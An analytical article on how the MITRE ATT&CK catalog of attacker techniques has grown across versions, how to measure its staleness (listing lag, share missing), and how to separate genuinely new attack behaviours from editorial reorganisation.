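# Growth of MITRE ATT&amp;CK as a measure of how fast attack catalogs go stale

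## What the MITRE ATT&amp;CK catalog lists and what would make it stale

MITRE ATT&CK is a free public catalog of the ways real attackers break into computer systems and operate inside them. The MITRE Corporation, an American not-for-profit organisation, maintains it and publishes a new version about twice a year. Security teams use it to plan their defences. Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018) describe several uses in *MITRE ATT&CK*, including rehearsing known attacks, finding gaps in an organisation's monitoring and comparing security products before a purchase. A team that writes a plan from the catalog in January may still be using it in December, and attackers will have changed some of their methods by then. How soon does a written list of attacks start to omit methods that attackers use?

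ATT&CK is convenient for studying how fast attack catalogs go stale because it is a living catalog, meaning one with a maintainer, numbered versions and a standing process for changing it. MITRE keeps the old versions public, so anyone can compare the 2019 list with the attacks of 2024. The same question applies to researchers' lists of AI risks and to the capability triggers in AI developers' safety frameworks, which are stated capabilities that oblige the developer to add safeguards or stop once a model has them. People plan against those lists too, while AI systems keep changing.

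### One entry, from goal to procedure

On 1 March 2024, a spam distributor that the security company Proofpoint tracks as TA571 sent more than 100,000 emails to thousands of organisations. The attachment opened a fake Microsoft Word page showing an error message. A button marked "How to fix" copied a command to the victim's clipboard. The page then told the victim to open PowerShell, a Windows command-line tool, and right-click, which pasted and ran the command. Proofpoint's *From Clipboard to Compromise* traces the malware that followed. Other attackers used the same trick, which researchers now call ClickFix, and ATT&CK has had an entry for it since 2025. MITRE's *User Execution* (2025) lists it as Malicious Copy and Paste, number T1204.004.

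MITRE files Malicious Copy and Paste under the tactic Execution. A tactic is an attacker's immediate goal, such as getting in or moving to another machine, and Execution means running the attacker's own code. A technique is a way of reaching that goal. The technique here is User Execution (T1204), in which the victim runs the code. Malicious Copy and Paste is a sub-technique, a more specific variant in which the victim runs the code by pasting it into a command line. A procedure is what one particular attacker did. MITRE lists several procedures under this entry, including ClickFix lures by the hacking groups Kimsuky and MuddyWater, and fake CAPTCHA tests that deliver the Vidar malware.

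Procedures have no numbers of their own and are not included in a count of entries. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the example of an attacker who uses PowerShell to inject code into lsass.exe, a Windows process that holds login credentials, and then reads the credentials from its memory. This single procedure involves three entries: PowerShell, process injection and credential dumping. Attackers change procedures all the time, and Strom and colleagues concede that defenders often cannot know all of them in advance. A count of entries therefore misses much of what attackers change from month to month.

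MITRE can also extend an existing entry to cover a somewhat different behaviour without creating a new entry. One procedure under Malicious Copy and Paste involves software named Kali365, which shows the victim a device code to copy and paste into a login process, rather than a command to paste into a terminal.

Each technique and each sub-technique counts as one entry. A sub-technique has exactly one parent technique, but a technique can serve several goals, or tactics, and so appear in several columns of the ATT&CK matrix, which has one column per tactic. In 2020, for example, Process Injection appeared under both Defense Evasion and Privilege Escalation. Counting boxes in the matrix would count such techniques more than once, so it is safer to count ID numbers.

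### Origin, domains and version numbers

ATT&CK grew out of exercises in FMX, a research environment that MITRE ran from 2010 on a heavily monitored part of its own corporate network. One team imitated known intruders while another tried to detect them, and both needed a common vocabulary for what the intruders did. MITRE built the first ATT&CK model in September 2013, for Windows networks, and released it to the public in May 2015 with 96 techniques under 9 tactics. In keeping with its original purpose, the catalog still covers behaviour that a defender might observe and leaves the listing of software weaknesses to other MITRE projects.

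ATT&CK has three domains. Enterprise, which covers office networks, servers and cloud services, is by far the largest, with 706 entries in version 20, released by MITRE on 13 October 2026. Mobile covers Android and iOS devices and dates from 2017. The third domain, added in 2020, covers industrial control systems, the computers that run facilities such as water plants. Each domain has its own tactics and techniques, so anyone citing a growth figure needs to say which domain it covers.

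Each version of the catalog has a major and a minor number. According to MITRE's *Version History*, the major number rises with each regular release, and the minor number rises with small releases that correct typos and data and typically add no new content. Version 17.1 is therefore, for most purposes, version 17 with corrections. Numbering begins with version 1.0 in January 2018, nearly three years after the first public release. MITRE published three major versions in 2019 and two in 2020, and has published them in April and October since 2021. Because the number of major versions per year varied early on, growth per version is a poor guide to growth per year in that period.

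Individual entries have version numbers of the same form, so the two are easy to confuse. MITRE's *Updates* (2018) introduced entry version numbers in October of that year. The major number rises when MITRE renames a technique or changes its scope, and the minor number rises when it changes details such as examples or references. Malicious Copy and Paste is at version 1.1, so MITRE has revised its details since creating it but has not changed its name or scope.

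### What gets an entry

An admission rule is the evidence that a catalog's maintainers demand before they list something. For ATT&CK the heart of it is use by real attackers, and most of the evidence comes from public reports on advanced persistent threats, the trade's term for organised groups that conduct targeted and lasting intrusions. Strom and colleagues nevertheless allow a range of evidence, in four categories:

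- *Reported* behaviour has public evidence of malicious use.
- *Reported, non-public* behaviour has private evidence of use, while public sources show that the technique exists.
- *Underreported* behaviour is probably in use, but the people who know are unable or unwilling to publish, and MITRE weighs the credibility of the source.
- *Unreported* behaviour has no known malicious use. It may come from published research by red teams, the specialists who attack systems in order to test them, and MITRE judges how useful the technique is and how likely attackers are to adopt it.

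The allowance for unreported behaviour is hard to reconcile with what MITRE tells contributors today. MITRE's *Contribute* guidelines exclude hypothetical techniques, laboratory demonstrations and anything that only red teams have done. Yet its frequently asked questions still name public research on new techniques as a source, because attackers often adopt such techniques quickly. The stricter wording probably applies now, because the frequently asked questions are at least partly out of date. Their list of platforms omits ESXi, VMware's system for running virtual machines, which MITRE added in April 2025 (*Updates*, 2025). Under the older rule, MITRE could add a technique before the first known attack. The stricter rule requires a known attack first, so comparing an early version of the catalog with a recent one mixes entries added under different rules.

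Anybody can submit. Strom and colleagues expect proposals from analysts who track hacking groups, from defenders who see intrusions as they happen, and from red teams. MITRE credits seven contributors for Malicious Copy and Paste, among them the firm ReliaQuest and individuals at Cyble and AhnLab. A proposal must describe the behaviour, give references or other evidence that real adversaries used it, name the closest existing entry and explain the difference. MITRE then decides. It gives priority to commonly used behaviour with clear public references, and promises nobody a place. (The Advisory Council that MITRE (2026) announced in February supports the programme's long-term stewardship.)

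When MITRE documents a group's use of a technique, it also evaluates the source. Its staff check whether a report is consistent, whether its publisher has been reliable before, whether analysts respect it, whether it shows its evidence and gaps, and whether other sources support it. They even consider spelling mistakes. They can accept a social media post, but not leaked or classified material. These tests are reasonable, but MITRE has limited information to apply them to, because victims and investigators never publish the vast majority of the incidents they discover.

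Evidence that attackers use a behaviour is still not enough to give it an entry. MITRE can respond to a new behaviour by adding a technique, adding a sub-technique or widening the description of something already listed. Its staff ask whether the behaviour works differently from similar ones, whether defenders would need other means to detect or prevent it, and whether they would think of it as separate. Strom and colleagues explain that process injection, in which malicious code hides inside a harmless running program, has its own technique because many groups use it and its core is distinct from related methods. SQL injection, in which an attacker feeds database commands through a badly secured web form, is one of the most common attacks on the web, but attackers use it to exploit a flaw in an exposed application, so Exploit Public-Facing Application already covers it. A reader who searched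 the list of names for SQL injection would wrongly conclude that MITRE had overlooked it.

The ATT&CK design document calls the process of building the catalog "as much of an art as it is a science". Other careful editors working from the same reports would have produced a different number of entries.

### How entries leave

MITRE also removes entries by revoking them (replacing them with other entries) or deprecating them (retiring them without a replacement). MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October treats revocation, deprecation and deletion from the data files as separate cases. The distinction between revocation and deprecation was less clear in 2020, when Strom and colleagues still listed merging techniques as one reason for deprecation. A deprecated entry disappears from the matrix but stays in the data, which helps anyone tracing its history.

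Removals are the reason for keeping two measures of growth apart:

> net growth = entries in the later version − entries in the earlier version
>
> gross additions = net growth + entries removed between the two

If a catalog grows from 100 entries to 105 while its maintainers retire three old ones, net growth is 5 and gross additions are 8. Gross additions are closer to the number of entries somebody had to write, though some may not be new in any useful sense. For example, version 20 restored Deliver Malicious Application via Other Means, a Mobile technique that MITRE had deprecated and that last appeared in version 11, which was current from April to October 2022. Restoring it raises the count for 2026 even if attackers did nothing new.

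### Three ways to go stale

A catalog is most plainly stale when it lacks a behaviour that attackers use, as ATT&CK lacked a specific entry for ClickFix until 2025. It can also lack a whole category of behaviour. The early catalog dealt mainly with intruders who steal information, and it had no tactic for attacks meant to destroy or disable until 2019, when MITRE added Impact to cover them. Targeted ransomware and disk-wiping attacks were already on the rise by then. A defender could have worked through every column of the older matrix without preparing for the damage these attacks cause.

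A catalog can also keep techniques that attackers no longer use. Defenders then waste effort building and testing detection for them. Deprecating those entries would fix this, but it is hard to get evidence that a technique has been abandoned. When reports of a technique stop, attackers may have dropped it, or defenders may have stopped writing about it because it is so familiar. Most incidents are not published, so the two are difficult to tell apart, and a cautious maintainer will leave the entry in.

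A catalog also goes stale when its categories no longer mark the distinctions that matter, even if every behaviour still fits somewhere. The first matrix treated data theft as a single tactic, Exfiltration. MITRE later made Collection a separate tactic because intruders gather data and send it out at different times, and defenders can catch them at different points. In April 2026, MITRE split Defense Evasion, which had covered both hiding from security software and switching it off, into Stealth and Defense Impairment (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026). The number of tactics has grown from 9 in 2015 to 15 in Enterprise, partly because MITRE absorbed a separate catalog on the preparation of attacks. This is more change than Strom and colleagues expected, since they thought tactics would stay fairly static because attackers' goals seldom change.

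Missing behaviour is the easiest of these problems to measure, and the three measures below all concern it. A catalog could do well on all three and still be full of obsolete entries or badly divided.

### Measuring what is missing

Listing lag is the time from the first documented malicious use of a behaviour to its appearance in the catalog:

> listing lag = release date of the first version with the entry − date of the first documented malicious use

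Proofpoint first saw ClickFix in a campaign on 1 March 2024. It published its report on 17 June, according to Malpedia's index record for the report, *From Clipboard to Compromise* (2024). MITRE created its ClickFix entry in March 2025 and released it in version 17. Help Net Security's *Released* lists it among that version's new attacker behaviours.

| Event | Date | Days before version 17 |
|---|---|---|
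| First use that Proofpoint observed | 1 March 2024 | 417 |
| Proofpoint's report | 17 June 2024 | 309 |
| MITRE creates the entry | 18 March 2025 | 35 |
| Version 17 released | 22 April 2025 | 0 |

The listing lag is at least 417 days, or nearly fourteen months, because someone may have used the trick before Proofpoint saw it. The lag measures how long defenders went without an entry, and it would be unfair to blame MITRE for all of it, because Proofpoint had not published its report during the first 108 days. The remaining 309 days include 31 October 2024, when MITRE released version 16 without the entry, four and a half months after the report.

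Whether the older catalog lacked ClickFix depends on whether one counts techniques or sub-techniques. According to a Tidal Cyber text reposted by CISO2CISO, the security firm had been warning its customers about the behaviour for months before version 17 and had filed it under the parent technique, User Execution. An analyst counting techniques would therefore find no lag, while one counting sub-techniques would find a gap of more than a year. Both approaches are defensible, but an analyst has to choose one before counting and apply it throughout.

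Listing lag concerns one behaviour at a time. To judge a whole version, one can ask what share of the current catalog it lacks:

> share missing by count = current entries with no equivalent in the older version ÷ all current entries

If MITRE only renumbers an entry, the older version still has an equivalent. The catalog's data files help identify these cases because each revoked entry has a "revoked-by" link, which MITRE's *Relationship Types* defines as pointing to its replacement.

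Attackers do not use all entries equally, and a defender may care more about how often the old list would have failed in practice:

> share missing by use = observed attacker actions with no entry in the older version ÷ all observed attacker actions in the period

An observed action can be defined as a "direct sighting", a term from MITRE's *ATT&CK Sightings*, a scheme for collecting reports of techniques in use. In a direct sighting, investigators find that an attacker actually carried out a technique on or against a victim's systems. For example, monitoring software on a machine might detect an attacker dumping credentials with the tool Mimikatz. MITRE asks for one report per attack, listing every technique detected, and each listed technique can count as one action.

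A hypothetical case shows how much the two shares can differ. A company froze its copy of a catalog at 100 entries. The maintainers have since added five, bringing their list to 105. Over the following year, investigators record 1,000 attacker actions, 12 of which use one of the five new entries.

> share missing by count = 5 ÷ 105 = 4.8%
>
> share missing by use = 12 ÷ 1,000 = 1.2%

The frozen list lacks nearly one entry in twenty and misses roughly one action in eighty. The gap arises because attackers used each new entry 2.4 times on average, against 9.5 times for an average entry in the current list. The two shares are linked in general:

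> share missing by use = share missing by count × (mean actions per missing entry ÷ mean actions per current entry)

In the toy case that is 4.8% × (2.4 ÷ 9.5), or 1.2% again. If attackers used new entries as often as old ones, the ratio would be 1 and the two shares would be equal. In a real catalog, new entries may well be used less often than average, since popular old techniques still work and some additions describe specialised attacks. But a single popular new entry can be enough to push the ratio above 1.

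ClickFix may be such a newcomer. *Malicious Copy and Paste*, from the security firm Red Canary's review of threats in 2025, ranks the technique eighth overall, with 448 detected threats and 13.9% of customers affected. It is one of 706 entries in today's Enterprise catalog, or 0.14%. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because Red Canary's figure is a share of customers rather than of actions, and one firm's customers are not a sample of all victims. Still, the technique reached about one in seven of those customers, so its absence from a list frozen in 2024 would be a significant omission.

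Share missing by use can understate how much a catalog misses. Analysts commonly record attacks in the catalog's vocabulary, so they may leave out an action that fits no entry in any version, or force it under the nearest heading. The toy case assumes that all 1,000 actions fitted the current list. If investigators had also recorded 20 actions that fitted neither list, the old list would have missed 32 of 1,020 actions, or 3.1%. The share missing by count would still have been 4.8%.

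## Counting the entries in each version

Most of the entry counts for ATT&CK come from MITRE's release notes. MITRE introduced sub-techniques in version 7 (MITRE, 2020), and its notes for every version since have given the number of techniques and sub-techniques. For example, MITRE (2021) lists 14 tactics, 185 techniques and 367 sub-techniques in the Enterprise domain for version 9. Only techniques and sub-techniques count as entries here, so the total for that version is 552. The table covers only the Enterprise domain, and its last column shows net growth since the previous version.

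| Version | First released | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Entries | Net growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First public matrix | May 2015 | 96 | none | 96 | |
| 1 | 16 January 2018 | 188 | none | 188 | 92 |
| 2 | 13 April 2018 | 219 | none | 219 | 31 |
| 3 | 23 October 2018 | no total given | none | no total given | |
| 4 | 30 April 2019 | no total given | none | no total given | |
| 5 | 31 July 2019 | no total given | none | no total given | 0 |
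| 6 | 24 October 2019 | 266 | none | 266 | 47 since version 2 |
| 7 | 8 July 2020 | 156 | 272 | 428 | 162 |
| 8 | 27 October 2020 | 177 | 348 | 525 | 97 |
| 9 | 29 April 2021 | 185 | 367 | 552 | 27 |
| 10 | 21 October 2021 | 188 | 379 | 567 | 15 |
| 11 | 25 April 2022 | 191 | 386 | 577 | 10 |
| 12 | 25 October 2022 | 193 | 401 | 594 | 17 |
| 13 | 25 April 2023 | 196 | 411 | 607 | 13 |
| 14 | 31 October 2023 | 201 | 424 | 625 | 18 |
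| 15 | 23 April 2024 | 202 | 435 | 637 | 12 |
| 16 | 31 October 2024 | 203 | 453 | 656 | 19 |
| 17 | 22 April 2025 | 211 | 468 | 679 | 23 |
| 18 | 28 October 2025 | 216 | 475 | 691 | 12 |
| 19 | 28 April 2026 | 222 | 475 | 697 | 6 |
| 20 | 13 October 2026 | 227 | 479 | 706 | 9 |

MITRE gave no totals for versions 3, 4 and 5, but the other notes narrow them down. Version 5 changed no techniques, so it has the same number as version 4. Version 4 added 21 techniques, 14 of them under the Impact tactic. The total rose by 47 between versions 2 and 6, so if MITRE removed nothing in that time, versions 3 and 6 added the other 26. In that case, version 3 had between 219 and 245 techniques, and version 4 had between 240 and 266. An analyst who needs exact totals can count the techniques in the archived data files, leaving out revoked and deprecated entries.

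The figure of 266 for version 6 comes from the notes for version 7, where MITRE says it reduced the techniques from 266 to 156. Route Fifty's *MITRE updates ATT&CK for the cloud* (2019), a news report from that December, gives the same number but describes it as including the Mobile matrix. This is apparently a mistake, since Mobile is a separate domain. MITRE dates version 1 to 16 January 2018 in its version history and to 6 January in its release notes, but the ten-day gap doesn't affect a rate measured over years.

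The figures are for the first release of each major version. MITRE published separate notes for version 19.2 in August 2026, so the row for version 20 includes anything MITRE added in that update.

### Growth from version 12 to version 20

Version 12 is a convenient starting point because MITRE released it four years before version 20 and two years after the large reorganisations of 2020. The calculation takes six steps:

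> entries in version 12 = 193 + 401 = 594
>
> entries in version 20 = 227 + 479 = 706
>
> net growth = 706 − 594 = 112 entries
>
> growth per year = 112 ÷ 4 = 28 entries
>
> compound growth rate = (706 ÷ 594)^(1/4) − 1 = 4.4% a year
>
> doubling time = ln 2 ÷ ln 1.044 = about 16 years

The compound rate is the constant yearly percentage by which 594 entries would grow to 706 in four years. The interval is twelve days short of four years, which raises the rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point. At that rate, the catalog would pass 1,400 entries in about 2042.

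The 16-year doubling time assumes compound growth, in which the yearly number of new entries rises as the catalog gets bigger. If MITRE instead kept adding a net 28 entries a year, doubling would take 706 ÷ 28, or about 25 years. The record is too short to show which pattern is right. Between successive October releases since 2020, the catalog grew by 42, 27, 31, 31, 35 and 15 entries. The four middle figures are close to steady growth of 5% a year, but a constant 31 entries a year fits them almost as well. The latest increase, 2.2%, fits neither pattern.

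Growth varies even more from release to release. Since version 12, net growth per release has ranged from 6 entries in version 19 to 23 in version 17. Doubling a single release's growth to estimate yearly growth could therefore give anything from 12 to 46 entries a year.

Two other starting points show how much the answer depends on the choice of version. Versions 8 and 16 also came out in October, so the intervals are again close to whole years:

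| Starting point | Entries then | Years to version 20 | Net growth | Per year | Compound rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 8 | 525 | 6 | 181 | 30 | 5.1% | 14 years |
| Version 12 | 594 | 4 | 112 | 28 | 4.4% | 16 years |
| Version 16 | 656 | 2 | 50 | 25 | 3.7% | 19 years |

Moving the start by two years therefore changes the doubling time by two or three years. The end point matters too, because one slow year has added more than two years to the estimate. A year ago, the same calculation from version 12 to version 18 would have given 97 new entries in three years, a growth rate of 5.2% a year and a doubling time of just under 14 years. It seems safer to quote a range of 14 to 19 years than the single figure of 16, and to say which versions the range comes from.

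Counting only techniques instead of all entries makes little difference to the growth rate in this period. The number of techniques rose from 193 to 227, a compound rate of 4.1% a year and a doubling time of 17 years. Sub-techniques made up about two-thirds of the catalog at both dates, so the two counts grew at similar rates.

The net growth gives a rough estimate of the share of today's entries that a team still using version 12 is missing. If all 112 additional entries describe something version 12 didn't cover, the team lacks 112 ÷ 706, or 16%, of today's list. The true share could be lower, because some additions only reorganise older material, or higher, because removals offset some additions in the net figure.

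### The two breaks in 2020

No single growth rate can describe the whole period since 2015, because in 2020 MITRE changed both what counts as an entry and what the catalog covers.

Version 7 changed the unit being counted by introducing sub-techniques. The number of techniques fell from 266 to 156 (41%), while the total number of entries, including sub-techniques, rose from 266 to 428 (61%). The release mostly rearranged behaviours the catalog already covered. Many entries from 2021 are much narrower than those from 2019, so entries from the two years are not equivalent.

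Counting only techniques does not avoid the problem. Version 1 (January 2018) and version 10 (October 2021) each had 188 techniques, while the total number of entries tripled from 188 to 567. Neither measure gives a usable estimate of how many new behaviours attackers adopted.

The change of scope followed in version 8. MITRE retired PRE-ATT&CK, its separate catalog of what attackers do before they break in, and replaced it with two new Enterprise tactics, Reconnaissance (gathering information about a target) and Resource Development (acquiring or building what the attack needs). The Enterprise count rose by 97 entries, or 23%, in less than four months.

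At least 61 of the 97 added entries came from the two new tactics, by a rough estimate from the release notes. MITRE added or modified 28 entries for network devices such as routers and switches, added 8 unrelated to either network devices or the new tactics, and removed none. Even if all 28 network entries were new, that leaves 97 − 28 − 8 = 61 for the two tactics. A defender who had used both catalogs in 2019 would already have had a list covering this stage of an attack.

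MITRE had moved material in this way once before, on a smaller scale. In version 2 it added the Initial Access tactic and some Execution techniques to cover parts of PRE-ATT&CK. The total rose by 31, and MITRE attributes 23 of those to other additions, which leaves 8 for the move.

The effect on the growth rate is large. A calculation that starts at version 7 includes the change of scope, and one that starts at version 1 includes both changes:

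| Starting point | Breaks included | Net growth to version 20 | Compound rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 8 | none | 181 | 5.1% | 14 years |
| Version 7 | scope | 278 | 8.3% | 8.7 years |
| Version 1 | unit and scope | 518 | 16.3% | 4.6 years |

Starting from version 7 instead of version 8 shortens the doubling time by more than five years, even though the two versions are less than four months apart. Starting from the 96 techniques of May 2015 would shorten it further, to about four years.

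Readers can make this kind of calculation from published histories of the catalog. *See the Evolution of the MITRE ATT&CK Framework from 2015 to Now*, a timeline by the security software company D3 Security, lists 9 tactics and 96 techniques for the first matrix, and 188 techniques and 379 sub-techniques for version 10. These figures agree with MITRE's, but joining them with a line on a chart would show the catalog growing almost sixfold in six and a half years. A sounder chart would have one line for techniques up to version 6, a separate point for version 7 and a new line for entries from version 8.

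The first of those lines shows fast growth, from 188 techniques in version 1 to 266 in version 6, a little under two years later. That is 22% a year. Growth has probably slowed since then, but part of the early growth came from extending the catalog to more kinds of system. The catalog had 127 techniques in January 2017 and 169 in July. Of those 169, 140 applied to Windows and the other 29 came with the extension to Mac and Linux, so the extension accounts for most of the 42 techniques that MITRE added in those six months. Version 6 added cloud services. MITRE has continued to add platforms since 2020, but none of those additions raised the total by close to the 97 entries that version 8 added.

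It is possible to link the two lines, as statisticians do when they revise a price index, by multiplying the growth within each and leaving out the year between them:

> growth from version 1 to version 6 = 266 ÷ 188 = 1.41
>
> growth from version 8 to version 20 = 706 ÷ 525 = 1.34
>
> linked growth = 1.41 × 1.34 = 1.90

On this basis, the catalog has grown by about 90% since January 2018, compared with 276% using the raw totals. The linked figure is approximate because it leaves out any new behaviour MITRE added between October 2019 and October 2020, and it treats a percentage increase in techniques as equivalent to a percentage increase in entries.

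### What net growth leaves out

MITRE removes entries as well as adding them, so the number it adds is higher than the net growth. In version 17, for instance, it merged two sub-techniques about tricking a program into loading a malicious code library, because their scopes overlapped and users kept confusing them. That removed one entry, but the total still rose by 23, so MITRE must have added 24.

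The industrial domain provides a clearer case, because MITRE lists every revocation there by name. In April 2026 it introduced sub-techniques for industrial control systems, six years after it had done so for Enterprise:

> entries in version 18 = 83
>
> entries in version 19 = 79 + 18 = 97
>
> net growth = 97 − 83 = 14
>
> entries revoked = 9
>
> gross additions = 14 + 9 = 23

The 23 additions are 18 sub-techniques and five new parent techniques to hold them. Nine of the sub-techniques are the revoked entries under new numbers. Default Credentials, for example, became a sub-technique of Insecure Credentials. Counting gross additions corrects one error, but it also counts an old behaviour as new whenever MITRE gives it a new number.

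Some of version 19's additions to the Enterprise domain may also not show in the totals. Hermes Codex, a personal website, reports that MITRE revoked the techniques Impersonation and Email Spoofing and reissued them as sub-techniques of a new technique, Social Engineering. If that is right, MITRE added at least two sub-techniques and must have removed at least two others, because the number of Enterprise sub-techniques stayed at 475. With the two revoked techniques, there were at least four removals, so gross additions were at least 10 while net growth was 6. This reorganisation partly explains the slow growth of the past year.

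From version 12 to version 17, the number of Enterprise entries grew by a net 85. MITRE's notes list only one removal in that period, the sub-technique merged in version 17, so gross additions were 86. The difference was much larger in version 7, which introduced sub-techniques. All 272 of them were new entries, as were parent techniques such as Phishing and Hide Artifacts, so gross additions were well over 272, while net growth was 162.

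An analyst can count gross additions by comparing the active ID numbers in two successive versions. Numbers that appear only in the later version are additions, and those that appear only in the earlier one are removals. It is best to do this for each release and add up the results, because comparing version 12 directly with version 20 would miss any entry that MITRE added in one release and removed in a later one.

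MITRE also publishes files that mark the additions, including machine-readable changelogs and layers for the ATT&CK Navigator, its tool for colouring in the matrix. Counting the lines marked "addition" in a layer can overstate the number of new entries. MITRE's *April 2024 Enterprise Updates* (2024) lists one new sub-technique, T1574.014, three times, once for each of the tactics it serves. Adding up the early platform totals also overstates the size of the catalog, because many techniques applied to more than one system. In July 2017 MITRE had 140 techniques for Windows, 89 for Mac and 80 for Linux, which add up to 309, although the catalog contained only 169.

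### Mismatched counts in other sources

Security companies often mention the size of ATT&CK in passing, and their figures do not always match the version they name. Filling gaps in the table from such sources can easily introduce errors as large as a year's growth.

Some of the errors come from timing. *AttackIQ Includes MITRE ATT&CK's New Sub-Techniques for Customers* (Reiber, Kennedy and Peris, 2020) gave 156 techniques and 260 sub-techniques on 7 July 2020, the day before version 7 came out. These figures came from the trial version that MITRE had published in March. The finished version had 272 sub-techniques, so 260 was 12 too low.

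Other discrepancies come from mixing domains. The security firm CardinalOps described version 14 as containing over 800 techniques and sub-techniques, which is correct for all three domains together. MITRE's notes for that version give 625 entries for Enterprise, 114 for Mobile and 81 for industrial systems, or 820 in all. Comparing that total with the 706 Enterprise entries in version 20 would wrongly suggest that the catalog had shrunk by more than a tenth. The three-domain total for version 20 is 935.

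A writer can also copy a number correctly but misread its meaning. The security firm Praetorian wrote that 23 new techniques raised the total from 188 to 219 in April 2018, but the difference is 31. Praetorian evidently left out the techniques that came from PRE-ATT&CK, which MITRE counts separately in its notes.

A count attached to the wrong version is harder to notice, because the numbers are genuine. Suppose a writer gave version 12's totals, 193 techniques and 401 sub-techniques, as version 13's, which were 196 and 411. The total would be off by only 13 entries, but the starting point would be six months too late. Growth from 594 to 706 would then seem to have taken three and a half years, which gives a rate of 5.1% a year and a doubling time of 14 years instead of 16.

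## Separating new attacks from editorial changes

The growth rate of about 28 entries a year reflects MITRE's editing as well as new attacks. In version 19, for example, the Enterprise domain grew by only 6 entries. The *Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog* from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research group affiliated with MITRE, lists 23 entries added since version 18, so MITRE must have removed 17. Most of the 23 are older entries under new numbers. At most 5 cover something that version 18 left out, and attackers were probably doing all 5 before version 18 came out.

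To tell new attacks from editorial changes, someone has to read each added entry and assign it to one of a fixed set of categories.

### Five codes and the evidence for them

Coders can take the list of added entries from a changelog. *ATT&CK Sync*, from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, provides changelogs between any two versions it covers, along with machine-readable data files. For each entry, the coders then go down this table and stop at the first code that fits.

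| Code | What happened | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Restored | MITRE retired the entry in the past and has brought it back | The same entry in an older version, and a release note or data file showing its retirement |
| Reorganised | An older entry already covered the behaviour, and MITRE split, merged, moved or renumbered it | A "revoked-by" link, or a passage in the older version that covers the behaviour |
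| New platform | The behaviour is familiar, but the catalog has only just started to cover that kind of system | A matching entry for another system, and a release note that dates the new platform |
| Listed late | No older entry covered the behaviour, and attackers used it before the older version came out | A dated public report of malicious use from before that release |
| New behaviour | No older entry covered the behaviour, and its first known use came after the older version | The earliest dated report of use, and a record of where the coder searched |

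The codes are listed from easiest to hardest to prove. Coders can settle the first two using MITRE's own files. The last, "new behaviour", is always provisional because an earlier report of the behaviour could still turn up. Entries with too little evidence for any code stay undetermined, and the coders should publish how many there are.

Whether an attack counts as "listed late" or "new behaviour" depends on which older version the analyst chose for comparison. Proofpoint first saw the ClickFix trick in March 2024, and MITRE listed it in version 17. It was listed late compared with version 16, from October 2024, because MITRE could have included it in that release. Compared with version 12, from October 2022, it is a new behaviour, because a team with that four-year-old list could not have known about it when it saved its copy. Coders should therefore record the date of first use as well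 as the code, so that others can reclassify attacks using a different starting version.

References also help to identify old text, because MITRE notes when it retrieved each one. Version 19 added an entry on disabling the Windows Event Log, but MITRE retrieved several of the entry's references in 2021 and 2022. One is titled "T1562.002 - Disable Windows Event Logging", which includes the entry's old number. An old retrieval date is only a hint, though, since editors can copy a reference from one entry to another.

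### How two coders settle disagreements

Two people should code the entries separately, each recording the code, the evidence and the date of first use. If they disagree about a date, they should use the earlier one, provided its source describes malicious use against real targets rather than a research demonstration. Such use counts even if no victim has come forward.

Disagreements about whether an older entry already covered a behaviour are harder to resolve. One example is Query Public AI Services (T1682), which MITRE added in version 19 for attackers who use chatbots to research their targets. One coder might call it "reorganised" because Search Open Websites/Domains already covered online research, while the other might call it "listed late" because a chatbot collects and analyses the material for the attacker. They can test this by trying to describe a documented attack using only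 the text of version 18. If an old entry fits without stretching its meaning, the right code is "reorganised". MITRE's description explicitly distinguishes using AI services from searching websites directly, which favours "listed late".

If the test fails to settle the matter, a third person decides. The coders should still publish their original codes, so that readers can see how much of the result rests on judgment. They should also report how often they agreed, after correcting for chance. Cohen's kappa is the usual measure:

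> kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose each coder labels 18 of version 19's 23 additions as reorganised and 5 as something else, and they agree on 21 of them. They would agree on many of these by chance, since both use one label most of the time:

> observed agreement = 21 ÷ 23 = 91.3%
>
> agreement expected by chance = (18 ÷ 23)² + (5 ÷ 23)² = 66.0%
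>
> kappa = (0.913 − 0.660) ÷ (1 − 0.660) = 0.74

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The 91% agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because two people assigning labels at random in the same proportions would agree 66% of the time.

### Version 19: 23 additions, 18 of them reorganised

The table codes the 23 Enterprise additions of version 19 against version 18.

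| Added entries | Number | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Disable or Modify Tools and six sub-techniques | 7 | Reorganised |
| Disable or Modify System Firewall and three sub-techniques | 4 | Reorganised |
| Exploitation for Defense Impairment, Safe Mode Boot, Downgrade Attack, Prevent Command History Logging | 4 | Reorganised |
| Social Engineering, Impersonation, Email Spoofing | 3 | Reorganised |
| Generate Content and two sub-techniques | 3 | Listed late |
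| Query Public AI Services | 1 | Listed late |
| Hiding malicious content in invisible Unicode characters | 1 | Listed late |

The first three rows come from splitting Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment, which did not require attackers to do anything new. Hermes Codex's *CTI Analysis* (2026) explains that the split is useful to defenders because they have to respond to hidden malware and disabled security software in different ways.

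Someone comparing the matrices could easily mistake the Defense Impairment column for a set of new techniques. Rees's *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, a study aid for security exams, lists 18 techniques in that column in version 20. Twelve of them kept their old ID numbers. The other six, T1685 to T1690, got theirs in version 19, when MITRE folded the older technique T1562, Impair Defenses, into T1685 and its neighbours, so a new number doesn't prove that the content is new. A number can also stay the same when the scope changes, as when Stealth kept Defense Evasion's number, TA0005, although it covers less.

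Social Engineering (T1684) is harder to classify. Deception is one of the oldest attack methods, but it had no technique number of its own until 2026. PT Security's *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026) describes it as a parent technique for manipulation through any channel, including email, voice calls, messengers and help desks. Its two sub-techniques, Impersonation and Email Spoofing, are old entries. The parent may cover slightly more than they did, such as fraudulent recruiting. A coder who found a case that version 18 could not describe would change the parent's code to "listed late".

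Generate Content (T1683) covers making phishing lures, false identities, fake job postings and synthetic voices. MITRE says attackers can make this material by hand, commission it or use AI. People forged letters and doctored photographs long before AI, so the entry and its two sub-techniques count as listed late. This fits PT Security's summary of MITRE's approach, which says that the catalog focuses on behaviour rather than tools and that AI makes attacks faster and cheaper without changing the underlying actions.

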